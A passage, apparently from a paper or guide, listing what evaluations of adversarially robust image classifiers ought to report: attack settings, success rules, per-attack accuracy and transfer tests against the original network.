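- The number of test images and how the researchers chose them. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points, compared with 0.5 points for 10,000.
- The loss, the update rule, the step size or schedule, and the number of steps.
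- The starting points, the number of restarts and the target classes.
- How the attack computes gradients through any random or non-differentiable component, including the substitute derivative and the number of random draws per step.
- The rule for counting a success. The paper should say whether one successful run is enough, whether the attack keeps the best image or the last one, and how many times a random classifier gets to answer.

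Evaluations should report the accuracy under each separate attack alongside the combined figure. For adversarial interpolation, the combined figure of 36.45% alone would suggest a moderately robust network. Accuracy was 71.40% with cross-entropy and 37.54% with targeted DLR, so the standard cross-entropy attack failed on this network, which is a reason to try attacks designed for it.

Researchers who modify an existing network should also report the original network's accuracy under the same attacks, and test the modified network on adversarial images computed against the original. This transfer test needs no new attack method, and it helped expose the weakness of the neural ODE defense.

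Publishing the altered images lets others confirm the reported accuracy without rerunning the attack, much as the organizers of the two challenges did with the images entrants sent them. Others still need a description of the settings so they can run the same attack on a different model and compare the results.
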